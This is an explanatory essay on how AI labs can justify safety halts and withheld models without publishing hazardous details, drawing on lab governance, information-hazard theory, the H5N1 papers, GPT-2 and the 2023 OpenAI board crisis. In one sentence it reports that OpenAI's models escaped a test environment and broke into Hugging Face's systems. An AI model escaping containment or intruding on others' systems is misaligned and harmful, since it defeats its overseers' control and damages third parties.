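# How AI labs can explain sudden safety decisions without revealing dangerous details

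## Who can stop work at an AI lab for safety reasons, and who is owed an explanation?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are AI labs, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. A lab first trains a model on enormous amounts of data in a computation called a training run, which can last for months. It then tests the model and decides whether to release it. Every lab has at least one oversight body, meaning a board, trust, committee or officer with the power to interrupt this work on safety grounds. A safety intervention is a sudden decision to use that power.

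Such decisions are awkward to explain because part of the honest answer may be a hazardous detail, meaning a fact whose publication would help someone cause serious harm. If a model has worked out how to break into a common kind of server, for example, the method is a hazardous detail. A lab also has motives to hide details that are not hazardous, such as the embarrassing fact that nobody was watching the model at the time, or the valuable technique that made the model so capable. If the lab explains nothing, outsiders cannot tell why it is staying silent.

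### Safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Labs have tried to decide in advance when they will intervene by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risks. In a framework, a lab commits to strengthening its safeguards or halting when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a good framework would work. The lab pairs a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard of protection. If tests show that the risk has reached a set level, the lab must meet that standard or pause development or release until it can.

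OpenAI used its framework in roughly this way in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company slowed the release of its forthcoming model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

Most frameworks are much looser than the ideal. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%; the median was 18%. Companies tended to write that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, and a lab may behave better or worse than its documents.

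Vague thresholds make a halt harder to explain safely, because the lab has to justify each decision with the facts of the case, and those facts could help an attacker. A lab with a precise threshold can announce that a model crossed it and that the policy requires a halt, which tells an attacker almost nothing.

Labs also publish system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards, so they are a natural place to look for a lab's safety reasoning. But labs normally publish a card when they release the model. If a lab holds back the model that worries it most, the public may get no card for it.

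### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside the interests of stockholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this structure in October 2025 and obtained a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, in which the directors may consider only the mission. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to a review of the agreements by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

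The Safety and Security Committee handles OpenAI's day-to-day safety oversight. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Engadget reported that in September OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include Altman and could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

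When Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI's safety committee, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held up a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models too. He said the company had not pushed back. The dates and reasons for the two delays are still not public.

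Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence of staff who work on oversight. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so the public does not know exactly what the committee's approval right covers. The nonprofit's and the company's boards also overlapped almost completely, and Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone. The overlap began to shrink in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano is a founder of the field of AI alignment and an adviser at the US government centre that evaluates advanced models. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. In his government post he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model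 evaluations.

In public, at least, executives do most of the intervening. Altman explained the August slowdown, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the September decision to hold back another model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI last updated that document in April 2025, before the restructuring, and it contains nothing about the committee's power to stop a deployment. An employee who wanted to know who makes the final decision would have to read several documents together, some of which are not public.

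### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. It has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, explains that the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive.

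The Trust's influence over a particular model is mostly indirect: it chooses directors, who can overrule or replace management. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) found that the company's certificate of incorporation also requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the Trust's directors can object in time. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further, reporting that the Trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed when the report appeared, four days before the filing.

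A vacancy and the founders' voting power both weaken the Trust's majority. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by loops' count in early October the Trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the directors whom the Trust does not elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, Anthropic's staff could help to undo a safety decision by the Trust's directors.

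Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no comparable outside body. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it assigned review of its response to a dangerous capability to internal groups such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, and to a compliance council at Google. These councils can have real influence inside the company, but they have no power comparable to the OpenAI Foundation's right to dismiss directors. An intervention by one of them would be a decision of Google's management.

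### What an oversight body can do

Safety interventions come in four kinds.

- **Removing a leader.** OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.
- **Halting training or testing.** OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press.
- **Withholding or withdrawing a model.** A week after that pause, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
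- **Restricting access to a finding.** A lab does this when its model discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software and the lab tells only the people who can repair it.

The need to explain varies among these decisions. A lab cannot hide the dismissal of its chief executive, and the reasons may concern a person's conduct more than any technical secret. A training pause is invisible from outside, so a lab could in principle tell only its staff. Customers notice a withheld model only if they were expecting it. Even announcing a restricted finding is risky, because attackers would then know there is something to look for.

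### The audiences and their leverage

Staff have the most immediate leverage because they know enough to doubt a thin explanation and can resign or leak. They can use that leverage against a lab that fails to intervene as well as one that intervenes without good reason. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI when it announced the August pause, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

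Customers and business partners can take their work to a competitor. Companies harmed by a lab's models can make the incident public before the lab does. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

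Investors can sue or sell their shares. At Anthropic they can do little else, because public shareholders together hold at most 49.9% of the vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Selling became easy in November, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). An unexplained halt at Anthropic would now affect its share price within minutes.

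Governments can investigate, fine and regulate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI responded to this law and to European rules with a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the new document lacks some of the older framework's promises, including one to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. Regulators would find this weaker document easier to enforce.

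The public has the least formal power. People can stop using a product or press politicians to act. They can also panic, which is most likely when a warning frightens them without giving them a way to respond. A lab can brief its staff or a regulator in private, but anything it tells the public also reaches attackers.

### Why the best reasons may be the dangerous ones

An oversight body needs other people to carry out its decisions. Part-time directors depend on engineers to stop a training run and on executives not to restart it under another name, and these people comply more readily if they believe the decision was sound. Legal authority alone may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it gave almost no reasons, and he returned within days.

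So the body has to give reasons, but the more convincing ones can be more dangerous to publish. Suppose a committee halts a model because of its hacking ability. It could announce only that the model crossed a threshold. That is safe to publish, but the audience has to trust the tests and the people who ran them. Naming the software that the model broke into would be more convincing, but it would also show attackers where to look. A working copy of the attack would convince any expert who ran it, but criminals could use it too. Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information.

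However, the details that would persuade outsiders are not always dangerous to reveal. Much of what outsiders want to know is procedural, such as who made the decision, under which rule, on whose evidence, and how often the body has acted before. In 2025, Kolter would not disclose the number of delays. That number, which came out in court, could not have helped an attacker, and it was among the best evidence that his committee had real power.

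## Which details are dangerous to publish?

A true fact can do harm in several ways, and a lab needs to know which one applies before deciding what to cut. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these risks partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a skilled reader can work out the details. Bostrom also counts the knowledge that something is possible as an idea hazard, because once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb works, others are more likely to try to build one.

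An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Attackers have many options and no easy way to find the best one, so an expert who points to a promising option saves them the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

Secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

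### Three questions to ask about a fact

To decide whether a fact is too dangerous to publish, a lab can ask how much it would help the most capable likely attacker, how soon others would find it anyway, and what defenders lose by not knowing it. Most of the reasoning behind these questions comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020).

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may already have found the flaw, and a novice may not understand the explanation. The attacker to worry about is therefore the most capable one who does not already know the fact. A description of the principle helps experts, but a ready-made program helps almost anyone. If an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover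 is the most dangerous to publish.

If attackers will soon find a fact for themselves, secrecy delays them only briefly, though that may be long enough for a repair. Labs can stretch this argument too far by saying that a rival would have published the fact anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept that excuse, because every lab could use it and then everyone would publish. They suggest asking what the whole field should decide.

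How much defenders lose when a detail is withheld depends on whether they could have acted on it. Software companies can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master key system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Many misuses of AI are similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

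### Six facts a lab might hold

Suppose a lab's model finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used mail server, and the lab's safety committee cuts off access to the model. The committee knows six things that outsiders would like to know.

| Fact | Help to an attacker | Would others find it soon? | What defenders lose if they don't know | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of attack | Very large | Perhaps, as other models improve | The server's makers cannot repair it | Tell the makers now; consider publishing after the repair |
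| Target | Large, because it narrows the search | Perhaps, after searching many programs | Users cannot disconnect or watch the server | Withhold until the repair, unless users can protect themselves at once |
| Overall test score | Small | Yes, by testing similar models | They cannot judge how urgently to prepare | Publish |
| Threshold crossed | Very small | Probably | They miss a general warning | Publish |
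| Date of discovery | Usually none | No | They cannot judge whether the lab acted promptly | Publish, at least to the month |
| Internal security measures | Large for someone trying to steal the model | No | Little, since outsiders cannot repair them | Publish the general standard; withhold the layout |

Some of these defaults have exceptions. An overall score is fairly safe, but a breakdown by task could show criminals which kinds of attack the model does best. Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold reveals more if nobody had thought the ability was possible. Publishing a date is risky if an attacker can match it to a public change in a particular program.

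Publishing everything about a system's security works for open-source software, because many people read the code and can spot and correct mistakes. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast with armies, which do not publish the location of their land mines because they have little to learn from outsiders. A lab's internal defences are closer to the army's case, although the lab can still let a few trusted experts inspect them.

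### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-documented attempt to cut dangerous details from a publication comes from biology. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. Fouchier's team presented its results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 but left out some details, as it recounted in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). The teams also submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

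The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board had no legal power to stop publication, but in late 2011 it unanimously recommended that neither paper appear in full. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. People involved said this had never happened before.

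The board was willing to publish the finding that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Nobody had known this before, and health officials needed to know it. But the board wanted to withhold the methods because it thought others could use them to make the virus.

However, some scientists needed the recipe to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. The journals' editors therefore agreed to consider the cuts only if the government found a way to give the full papers to the right researchers and health officials. The government had not found one by the time the board met again in March 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which eventually lasted more than eight months.

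At the March meeting the board partly reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The researchers had supplied new data and explanations since the first review. One of them clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when it was put directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not let anyone build a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They also gave more weight to the benefits for surveillance, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information.

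The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help an attacker. They also doubted that health officials could use the mutations soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus. Even the majority wanted the paper to leave out any additional information that would make a lethal airborne virus possible.

New evidence can explain much of the reversal, but it also mattered that there was no way to get the full methods to defenders, so cutting them meant hiding them from defenders as well as attackers. Before publishing a redacted document, a lab should arrange a way to get the rest to the people who need it. It should also decide early what to withhold. Fouchier had already spoken in Malta by the time the board objected, and Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over secrecy draws attention to the information being withheld.

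The board later tried to turn its experience into guidance. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four warning signs: the research could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and an attacker would need little extra knowledge or skill. This list adds severity to the three questions above. The board thought that the possible harm, if grave enough, could outweigh everything else. It also admitted that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", as the split vote had shown.

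Withholding a fact can also hide a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases until someone had developed a treatment, so few other groups could work on one. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories later tested samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI lab could similarly halt a model because of a faulty test, then withhold the test details that would have revealed the fault.

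### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It first published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and then released larger ones in stages. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the lab time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

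Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was weak because software flaws can usually be fixed, but there is no similar fix for convincing fake text.

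When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not show whether the delay helped, because misuse might have been rare without it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay also hindered defenders. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to recognise as artificial, but that detection programs worked better after training on it. Researchers without a large model could not easily produce such text.

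Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release of GPT-2 but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied in effect that the field needed practice before the stakes rose. The stakes had risen by 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that this time there was real evidence of danger, because the model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

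### Why Anthropic published two attacks on encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic published full details of two attacks Mythos had found on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack worked against any system in use, so no production software had to change.

The more serious attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, and nobody had deployed it. Mythos found a way to halve HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack was on AES, a widely used cipher, but it only worked on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It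 was between 200 and 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far from practical, because the attacker would have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

Publishing was an easy decision under the three questions. Criminals had no HAWK signatures to forge, and NIST needed to know about the weakness before it chose a standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It then released its results and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

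Even so, the post gave away the general idea that an AI model could find such attacks for about $100,000 each, with guidance from people who were not experts in the relevant cryptography. Someone with a comparable model could now try the same approach on ciphers that people do use. But the defenders of those ciphers needed the same warning so they could begin checking for weaknesses.

The AES result also shows that a lab may need weeks to confirm an attack its model has found. Mythos took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the attack had been on a deployed cipher, Anthropic would have had to decide whom to tell while it was still unsure. Anthropic left open what researchers should do in that case. The question became urgent in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced encryption weaknesses without naming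 them.

### A form for every restriction

Labs have mostly made these decisions informally. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that would leave a record. Before researchers withhold anything as hazardous, a committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
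3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
4. how much the researchers will release, on a scale from full publication to delayed release;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could sometimes replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes.

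The committee would then record in a public log the categories of material withheld, the level of access, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed. Outsiders could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have had no part in the original decision.

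Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, but that doesn't show whether a committee would withhold the right things. The procedure is also designed for research, where a week's delay does little harm. A lab that has just halted a training run may need to speak within hours, so it would have to make a provisional entry and complete the form later. Still, the five parts are a useful minimum for a safety committee. Most of the log entry is safe to publish, although a very specific category could help readers identify the target.

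### When "hazardous" is an excuse

A lab can call material hazardous to hide a mistake or a trade secret, or to avoid an admission that could hurt it in court. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity".

Bostrom's term "information hazard" makes the confusion easier because it covers information that may harm anyone, including the organisation that holds it. He lists the risk of strengthening an enemy separately from the risks of losing intellectual property and of embarrassment, but he counts all of them as information hazards. A company could therefore truthfully call an embarrassing email an information hazard, even if it contained no dangerous details.

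Claims of danger can also serve as advertising, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Anthropic later made a model of the same class as Mythos generally available with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused the company of having "played the media like a fiddle" and compared the episode to GPT-2. The accusation is hard to prove, because a company can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the publicity, and safeguards can make a model safer to release than it was before. But such accusations give labs another reason to publish the evidence that would not help an attacker.

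The first part of Navaie's form is the most useful check. If the committee cannot describe an attacker and what that attacker would do with the fact, the fact is not hazardous. Under this test, the news that a lab ignored a warning for three weeks would not count as hazardous, even if the lab wanted to hide it. The date for reconsideration also helps, because many software flaws stop being dangerous once users have installed the fix. A lab that still refuses to discuss such a flaw a year later should have to give a new reason.

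Navaie's scheme is weak here because it uses the same scale of access for hazards and trade secrets. A trade secret may be legitimate to protect, but it has no attacker to describe, so a company would have to leave that part of the form blank or invent a threat. It would be better to label each redaction with its reason, such as "security", "commercial" or "legal", and to have people outside the affected team assign the labels. The law recognises only some of these reasons, but a lab can separate them even where no law requires it.

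Some details are both dangerous and embarrassing. For example, a lab might have left a server unprotected, so that thieves could have copied a model. The lab can admit at once that it found a serious security gap, and say when it closed the gap, without describing the server.

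## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive without giving reasons?

OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour when it dismissed him in November 2023. The examples directors gave later concerned product launches, an investment fund and safety reviews, and would not have helped an attacker. The board therefore had no hazardous details to protect, so the case is better evidence about the harm done by giving no reasons than about the harm done by keeping a model's abilities secret.

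The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members at the time, including Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who was also the company's president. The other four made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

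### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes the document and other evidence from a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026.

Altman found out the next day, shortly before everyone else. He joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and would soon announce it. This account comes from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, as retold by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Brockman chaired the board but did not know what the other directors were doing, according to Fortune (2024). Murati at least knew that they were worried, because she had supplied much of their evidence. WilmerHale,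 a law firm that later investigated the removal, found that the board had given key stakeholders no advance notice.

That Friday afternoon, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. They thanked Altman for his contributions and predicted a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president.

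Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that shares in Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, fell 1.7%, a loss of nearly $47 billion in market value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to continue the partnership, but the company would not comment on the accusation.

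On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that executives had since spoken to the board several times. He ruled out malfeasance and any connection with OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed the memo in full.

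That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board issued a second statement, in which it stood by its decision and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency", which restated its original charge. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement. By then she was trying to rehire Altman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

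By Monday Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft, and the staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed too. At least nine in ten employees signed. Field puts the final number at more than 750, while 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, gives more than 700 out of about 770.

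On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI formally reinstated him on 29 November, with a new board led by Bret Taylor, a technology executive. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

### What people believed in the meantime

Companies often give no reason when an executive leaves. More unusually, OpenAI's board publicly accused its chief executive of dishonesty and then declined to support the accusation, so people assumed there was more to the story.

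Robison collected several theories on the first day. One reporter pointed out that Altman had been raising money for a separate investment fund. Another suspected a quarrel over whether OpenAI should pursue profit or stay a nonprofit. An event organiser wrote that everyone wanted to know how much money the company was losing.

The most dramatic theory was that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough that frightened the board, though the directors had never alleged this. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* attributed such speculation to the board's silence, and quoted a person familiar with the directors' thinking who said that no recent leap in ability had prompted the decision. That denial came from an anonymous source several days later, when the board could have issued one itself on Friday in a single sentence. A false rumour like this can do some of the harm of a real disclosure,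 because rivals and thieves may think the lab has something worth stealing.

Lightcap's memo in effect denied this, but it also made the board's decision harder to defend. An employee who read that Altman was removed over a "breakdown in communication" could reasonably have concluded that the directors had risked the company over a personal quarrel. The Axios source gave a stronger version of the same reason. The directors thought their main duty was to ensure that OpenAI developed powerful AI safely, and they did not believe they could do that if they could not trust what Altman told them. The directors needed to make that argument themselves before the staff took sides.

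Some of the confusion lasted until at least June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the board had acted on concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety", even though OpenAI had already published a finding to the contrary.

### What came out later

The finding came from WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words and kept the full report private.

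WilmerHale found that the old board's first statement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had played no part. WilmerHale also found that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but that it had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never explained what he had done to lose the directors' trust.

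Toner gave some examples in a podcast interview that May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper praising Anthropic's approach to safety. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened anyone. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

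Much more emerged from a lawsuit brought in 2024 by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in April 2026, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The witnesses spoke under oath, but a business rival's lawyers chose many of the questions.

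McCauley's deposition contains the clearest list of reasons. In a passage reproduced by Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer put six incidents to her and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision or deepened the board's concerns:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
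- He had not disclosed that OpenAI released a test of GPT-4 in India without that board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave.
- He had wrongly claimed that the legal department considered a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, unnecessary.

Paul Christiano, one of the safety experts OpenAI considered for its board in 2023, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board almost three years later.

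Three of the six incidents involve safety reviews, but they don't contradict Lightcap or WilmerHale, because the directors had no particular dangerous model in mind. Their complaint was that they could not rely on Altman to tell them whether anyone had checked a model before OpenAI released it. A board that depends on management for its information cannot do much about safety if that information is wrong. Describing the decision as "not related to safety" was therefore true in a narrow sense, but it hid the best argument for the decision.

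Murati later supported the last item on the list. She testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. However, Murati also described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related".

### Altman's and OpenAI's side

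Altman denied the central charge at the trial. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. His conditions included the departure of the directors who had fired him.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pointed out how little the directors had checked. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had also repeated her claims that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Sutskever admitted that he had not tried to verify either claim with the people involved. Asked why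 he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

Sutskever testified that he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director of OpenAI, and that at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. Altman could therefore have had an honest reason to want her off the board, although that would not excuse misquoting McCauley.

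WilmerHale's review also supports Altman, but outsiders cannot judge how much weight it deserves. Two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Publishing the report with witnesses' names removed might have addressed McCauley's concern.

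### Why did the directors say so little?

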